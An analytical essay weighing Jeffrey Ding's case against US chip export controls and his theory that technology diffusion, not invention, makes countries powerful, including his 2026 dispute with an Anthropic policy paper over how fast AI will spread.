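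The first Chinese reactions were quiet. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a collection of translations from the following week, says this was partly because the Communist Party was holding its five-yearly congress and nobody wanted to draw attention to a setback. The China Semiconductor Industry Association and the foreign ministry both complained that Washington was stretching the idea of national security, and stressed the damage to global supply chains more than the damage to China.

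Independent commentators were franker, and many acknowledged that the effects could be devastating. The most detailed plan came from Semiconductor Bellwether, a popular WeChat account about the chip industry. Its authors wrote that China's main problem had changed. It had been a lack of cutting-edge knowledge, and now it was a lack of Chinese equipment for making chips. They recommended that manufacturers:

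- go back to older and simpler chips, which have a bigger market and which China could make with its own machines;
- build new factories quickly, since Chinese-funded ones made only 5% of the world's output;
- keep working with Japan and Europe, whose interests differ from America's;
- buy Chinese equipment and materials even where the rules still allowed American ones, so that Chinese suppliers could learn from their customers.

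This is Tie's 2019 argument with an extra step. Tie had assumed that Chinese chip companies would improve once they had customers. By 2022 the companies also needed machines they could no longer freely import, so the authors wanted China to build up its machine makers first and return to advanced chips later.

Others were more confident. The economist Larry Lang claimed that China had 73% of the world chip market and that no country could beat a market that size with technology alone. One of the most popular replies was "If I may ask, can our market produce technology?" Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist Global Times, thought China should simply concentrate on economic growth.

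These collections help show how typical ChinAI's selection was. The writers in ChinAI #20 and the laboratory staff in #73 took China's dependence on American technology for granted, as did the Securities Times and Tie in 2019 and the WeChat analysts in 2022. This view was common among Chinese people who followed the industry closely. Those ChinAI issues contain little of the official protest and corporate reassurance that CSET and ChinaTalk also found. The selection is sensible for judging how strong Chinese AI was, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how Beijing might retaliate.

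### Ding's argument against the controls

Ding opposed the chip controls from the start. In ChinAI #233, from August 2023, he repeated his view from the previous autumn that, in technology competition with China, the benefits of "promote" policies, which build up America's own research, industry and workforce, will "always outweigh" those of "protect" policies, which keep technology from China. He asked how such restrictions would look thirty years later.

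This alone doesn't show that the controls were a mistake, because a government can do both. The Biden administration did, approving large subsidies for American chipmaking two months before it announced the controls. Ding's argument also depends on protection having a serious drawback. He has in mind the effect Tie welcomed in 2019, that cutting off foreign chips pushes Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers and help them improve.

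Whether the controls help the US on balance depends on when AI begins to affect national power. Ding thinks that if this takes a decade or more, the spur to Chinese chipmaking outweighs the short delay to Chinese AI. Suppose, as an illustration, that the controls keep Chinese AI two years behind where it would otherwise be until 2030, and lead China to make all the advanced chips it needs by 2036 instead of 2042. If AI transforms armies and economies in 2029, the US benefits from the delay, and the spur comes too late to matter. If that happens in 2038, the delay is over and China no longer needs American chips, which it would still have needed without the controls.

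In October 2022, Gregory Allen of CSIS gave the best reply to the claim that sanctions would spur Chinese companies to replace American chips. In *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, he wrote that an earlier, narrower step, stopping only chip sales, would not have made sense by itself because it would have left Chinese companies free to make replacements with American software and machines. The new rules also covered chip design software, manufacturing equipment and its components, so Chinese companies would want to replace American chips but would find it much harder.

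Another objection is that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. China already had hundreds of AI chip start-ups in 2018, so only what has happened beyond that can be attributed to the controls. Ding can answer that money and ambition were not enough while the best customers bought from Nvidia. The disagreement is then about how much extra demand for Chinese chips the controls created, which is hard to measure because Beijing was also spending heavily on chips throughout.

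In 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, focused on the delay they cause. It cited a remark by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Liang was well placed to know, so his remark is good evidence that the controls hurt. But Ding accepts that they cause a delay, and the remark doesn't show whether that delay is worth the drawbacks.

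### Do the controls bind?

The controls have not stopped Chinese chipmaking from advancing. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, although the US had tried to keep Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from going beyond 10 nanometres (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). CSIS called it a legitimate breakthrough but still behind the world's best. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which Zhang (2026) saw as part of Beijing's push for a self-sufficient system of models, software and domestic chips. In June Ding devoted ChinAI #361 to CANN, the software developers use to program Huawei's AI chips.

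Getting enough chips has been a bigger problem. In November 2024 Chinese suppliers and telecoms companies thought the country had enough AI chips for the moment but expected a shortage before long, according to ETO's *AI accelerates Chinese R&D, frustrates job hunters* (2024), a digest of the Chinese press. Ten months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI processors need, as the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

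The controls constrain Chinese companies, but those companies are still making progress. Both facts are compatible with Ding's argument, since he never claimed the controls would have no effect. Evidence of a large and growing delay while Chinese chipmaking makes no progress would count against him. The memory shortage suggests this is happening, though the progress since 2023 suggests otherwise.

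In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, and reports cited Huawei's rapid progress as a big reason. If those reports are right, the growth of a Chinese competitor helped persuade Washington to loosen its own controls, which supports part of Ding's argument. According to a November report on DigiTimes' *News tagged Ascend*, a page of reports on Huawei's AI chips, Beijing had barred ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. The ban is more awkward for Ding, because it suggests that after three years of controls Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia and that Beijing had to force them to switch.

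The argument in Washington continued in 2026, when a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to bring allied countries' limits on chipmaking machines into line with America's. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report on 14 May arguing that advanced chips remain essential for training the best models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls because it competes with Chinese developers, but Huawei's memory shortage is some independent evidence for its claim.

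## Why Ding puts the spread of technology ahead of invention

Ding's doubts about the arms race narrative rest on a theory of how technology makes countries powerful, which he developed in his 2021 Oxford doctorate and his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. The theory separates innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce technical advances that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread and adopt technical advances across its economy. Most comparisons of American and Chinese AI are about innovation. Ding thinks diffusion better predicts which country will keep growing for decades and therefore end up more powerful.

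### How a technology makes a country richer

The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have many uses. As Ding points out in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, their benefits depend on further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electricity raised productivity only after engineers improved power generation, factory owners reorganised their plants, and manufacturers developed appliances such as refrigerators. Most of the gain therefore comes from thousands of businesses working out how to use the technology.

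Spreading a new technology through an economy takes decades, since each industry has to find its own uses, change its processes and train its staff. A few brilliant researchers can invent a technology, but putting it into every factory and office takes many competent engineers. Ding therefore argues that the country that spreads engineering skills most widely will adopt new technology fastest. He calls the schools and training systems that spread these skills "skill infrastructure".

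A head start may not matter if another country adopts the technology faster. Suppose a technology raises the output of every business that adopts it by 20%, and all businesses are the same size. Country A starts two years before country B, but adoption rises by 2 percentage points a year in A and by 4 in B. Four years after A starts, 8% of businesses in each country use the technology, and national output is up 1.6% in both. By year 10, adoption has reached 20% in A and 32% in B, so output is up 4% in A and 6.4% in B.

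Ding argues against what political scientists call the leading-sector view, that a country becomes powerful by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. A government that believes this will fund advanced research and try to stop its best technology from leaking abroad, whereas one that agrees with Ding will train engineers and help ordinary businesses adopt new tools. He sees leading-sector thinking in Beijing too. He opened *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), a Foreign Affairs essay adapted from the book, with a 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping stressed the power of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history.

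### Three industrial revolutions

Ding credits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution more to iron machinery than to cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry that many accounts concentrate on. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he argues that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy. Mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, taught many of the people who did this work.

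Between 1870 and 1914, German scientists and companies led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American manufacturers in almost every industry used them to make interchangeable parts, and the US sustained faster growth than Germany or Britain.

Japan is the third case. In the 1980s its companies dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and quickly, which brought the productivity boom of the 1990s. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen count this as strong support for Ding, because the leading-sector view predicted a change of leader that did not happen (in Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews in the journal Asia Policy).

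Three episodes are a small sample, and the countries differed in many ways besides their engineers. Ding also compared software engineering skills with computer adoption in a larger group of countries. That comparison tests whether skills are linked to adoption, but not whether adoption is linked to national power.

Some economic research on growth supports Ding's view. In his February 2023 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, he cited Jakob Madsen's estimate that 93% of productivity increases in OECD countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cited Michelle Alexopoulos, who found that measures of how widely information about new products and processes spreads track later productivity better than research spending and patents do.

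### China's diffusion deficit

Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for a country whose capacity to spread new technologies lags well behind its capacity to invent them. He argues that China has one in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), a journal article that he circulated as a working paper in August 2022 and published online in 2023.

Ding's main historical comparison is with the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970, which he summarised in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024). Soviet engineers launched the first satellite. By 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other, and American officials worried that it was producing twice as many science PhDs as the US. But Soviet industry was slow to use what Soviet laboratories invented. In one multi-country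 comparison across nine fields, the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. CIA analysts concluded in 1969 that no major Soviet industry matched the West in its average level of technology. By the 1970s, Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

The Soviet case shows that a country can be good at inventing technology but bad at spreading it, though it isn't a close match for China. Soviet factory managers worked to a plan and faced little competition, whereas Chinese companies compete fiercely. Ding also accepts that mobile payments spread widely in China.

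To measure countries' capacity for innovation and diffusion, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, into two groups. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group included how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group.

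| Average world rank | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Difference | 33.4 | 15.0 |

China ranks almost level with the US on innovation but 20 places below it on diffusion. The US also ranks much lower on diffusion than on innovation, so the method may partly explain China's low diffusion ranking. Small rich countries may do especially well on the diffusion indicators, which would lower the rankings of both large countries. The result also depends on Ding's judgement about which indicators measure innovation and which measure diffusion.

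Figures on what businesses use are more direct evidence. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding reports that American companies had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Chinese businesses were also slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots, and by 2020 fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized ones had started using data-based predictions to improve their work. Ding partly blames the government, whose censorship and rules on keeping data in the country made foreign cloud services hard to use. Large state-owned companies also worried about the security of moving their data to the cloud.

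Another of his figures is less convincing. He counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–21, and found 29 in China and 159 in the US. He treated having one such researcher as a minimum standard for training average AI engineers. But the count measures research, the kind of evidence he criticises others for relying on, and it doesn't account for how many students each university teaches.

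Ding made this argument to Congress twice in 2023. In February he pointed out that the commission's latest annual report used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. In September he gave the Senate intelligence committee *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). He told both bodies to stay calm about China and to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. He also wanted more support for community colleges and for services that help small businesses adopt new technology. He told the senators that American regulation of AI would not let China race ahead.

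### Whether the deficit persists

Much of this evidence is now old. In September 2024, Ding was still citing a 2017 report that ranked China 83rd in an international index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the US. In May 2026, he said that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, but he gave no year for the figure. If it is recent, the gap has barely narrowed since 2018.

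For AI itself, good comparisons between the two countries are scarce. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses whose transactions the company Ramp tracks paid for an AI product in September. That figure is high, but it covers only Ramp's sample, and a comparison would need a Chinese count made in the same way. Ding's evidence about language models is also hard to compare. He cites a Chinese report that many companies there don't really use large models, but he also says the problem isn't unique to China. In an April 2024 survey, only 7% of Americans used ChatGPT every day.

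China's deficit may not extend to factories. In *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, Zhou (2026) reported results that favoured China in physical uses of AI. Ding's figures on robots and smart sensors came largely from Chinese reports of 2019 and 2020, so China could have caught up since. Nobody has shown that the deficit holds for AI as a whole, but it probably persists in cloud computing and business software. This matters because many businesses get their AI through the cloud.

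### Objections from other scholars

The Asia Policy reviewers liked Ding's criticism of the leading-sector view but doubted how far his own theory applied. Daniel Drezner complained that the theory works only in hindsight, because policymakers can't tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answered that researchers have ways to estimate this early, such as Sergio Petralia's method of counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology. The objection now matters less for AI, since Ding's opponents also expect AI to change most industries.

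Drezner also thought the time lags were too long for any politician to act on and that the book was "devoid of politics". Ding pointed to the workforce programmes in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act as the right kind of investment. He added that leaders can still use a theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

Wei and Solingen raised a harder problem, which is that Ding doesn't specify which training systems work, so he risks identifying good ones by their countries' success. Ding conceded that he hadn't specified them, and replied that the form of training has changed, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, while its purpose has stayed the same. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because almost any successful country has had some training system that fits the description. The objection is weaker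 against his predictions about AI, because he has already named his indicators and said the US will adopt AI faster, and events can prove him wrong.

David Kang argued that Japan never had a chance of overtaking the US because it had too few people, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American income per head to match the US economy. Ding replied that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan came close in the early 1990s, with 85% of American GDP per head and 71% of American GDP. Those two figures can't be on the same basis, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people at 85% of the income per head would make an economy about 43% as large. The 71% presumably reflects a strong yen. Japan was a serious rival in productivity, the focus of Ding's theory, but Kang is right that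 it was a much weaker rival in total economic size.

Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI is a special case because it could replace workers and drive its own spread. Ding did not address this question in his reply to Drezner and colleagues, but it became the central issue in his dispute with Anthropic the following May.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two scenarios in which transformative AI has arrived by 2028. In one, the US government has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying the abilities of American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese government has pushed them into its economy and armed forces quickly enough to shift the balance of power.

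Anthropic's position is closer to Ding's than his response suggests. The company lists domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition and dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line. But it considers model intelligence the most important front. It also holds that a government can deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years", and that a lead in computing power will compound as models help build their successors. If those two claims are true, a head start matters far more than Ding's theory allows.

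Ding answered about two weeks later in ChinAI #360. He wrote that his book had confirmed that more than ten general-purpose technologies took a long time to be adopted. His research on electricity's effect on armies had found similarly slow change. Electricity mostly affected communications, transport and logistics, and had little effect on eye-catching weapons. Anthropic had based its reference to "weeks" on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have overhyped AI's role in drones.

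Ding also mocked Anthropic's dates. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would come in 2026 or 2027, and Ding read the new paper as moving the date to 2028. That is a misreading, or at least an ungenerous one, because Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems "to have arrived" in 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. Ding also accused Anthropic of assuming that China is bound to win at adoption, but Anthropic presents this as a danger rather than a certainty.

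On military use, the two sides may be measuring the speed of different things. An army that already has drones, networks and trained crews could install a better model in weeks, but one without them would need years to build them up. Ding made nearly the same distinction to the Senate in 2023, when he said that a military can field an advanced system quickly but be slow to adopt it throughout its branches. He also said that it might be right to put innovation first when judging military power.

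That concession matters most for cyberattacks. Anthropic's example is its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. A single intelligence agency could use such a model without waiting for the rest of the country to adopt AI. Ding's theory explains gains that come from widespread use, so it gives little reason to expect a delay here. He argues separately that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. Anthropic's own paper offers some support for this. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

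Ding's case about the economy as a whole depends on adoption staying slow. If both countries in the hypothetical example could raise adoption by 50 percentage points a year, Country A would finish in year 2, just as Country B began, and would be ahead until year 4. If Country A used those two years to invent something better, Country B might never catch up.

AI could speed up this kind of adoption by doing the engineering it requires. A country would then need fewer trained engineers and more chips to run the AI, which would undermine Ding's explanation of why some countries adopt faster. His forecast might still be right, since the US has far more chips than China. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

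The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. ChatGPT had been out for less than four years, and if Ramp's sample is at all typical, American businesses had started buying AI much faster than their predecessors took up electricity. But Benaich warns that paying for AI is different from deploying it widely or earning a return on it. A company that has bought a subscription can still take years to reorganise its work.

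In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the technology will. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, but slower progress on open-ended research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. This is evidence that AI cannot yet run its own development, but later models may do better, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly.

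Even full success at research would leave some delays. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They then ask whether regulators could speed up the trials too. Ding's comparison with electricity tends to make this question easy to overlook. Some of the delay in adopting a technology comes from rules and habits that people can change. If people changed them, AI could spread much faster than electricity did, and the first country to make those changes would gain the most, even if another country had better models.
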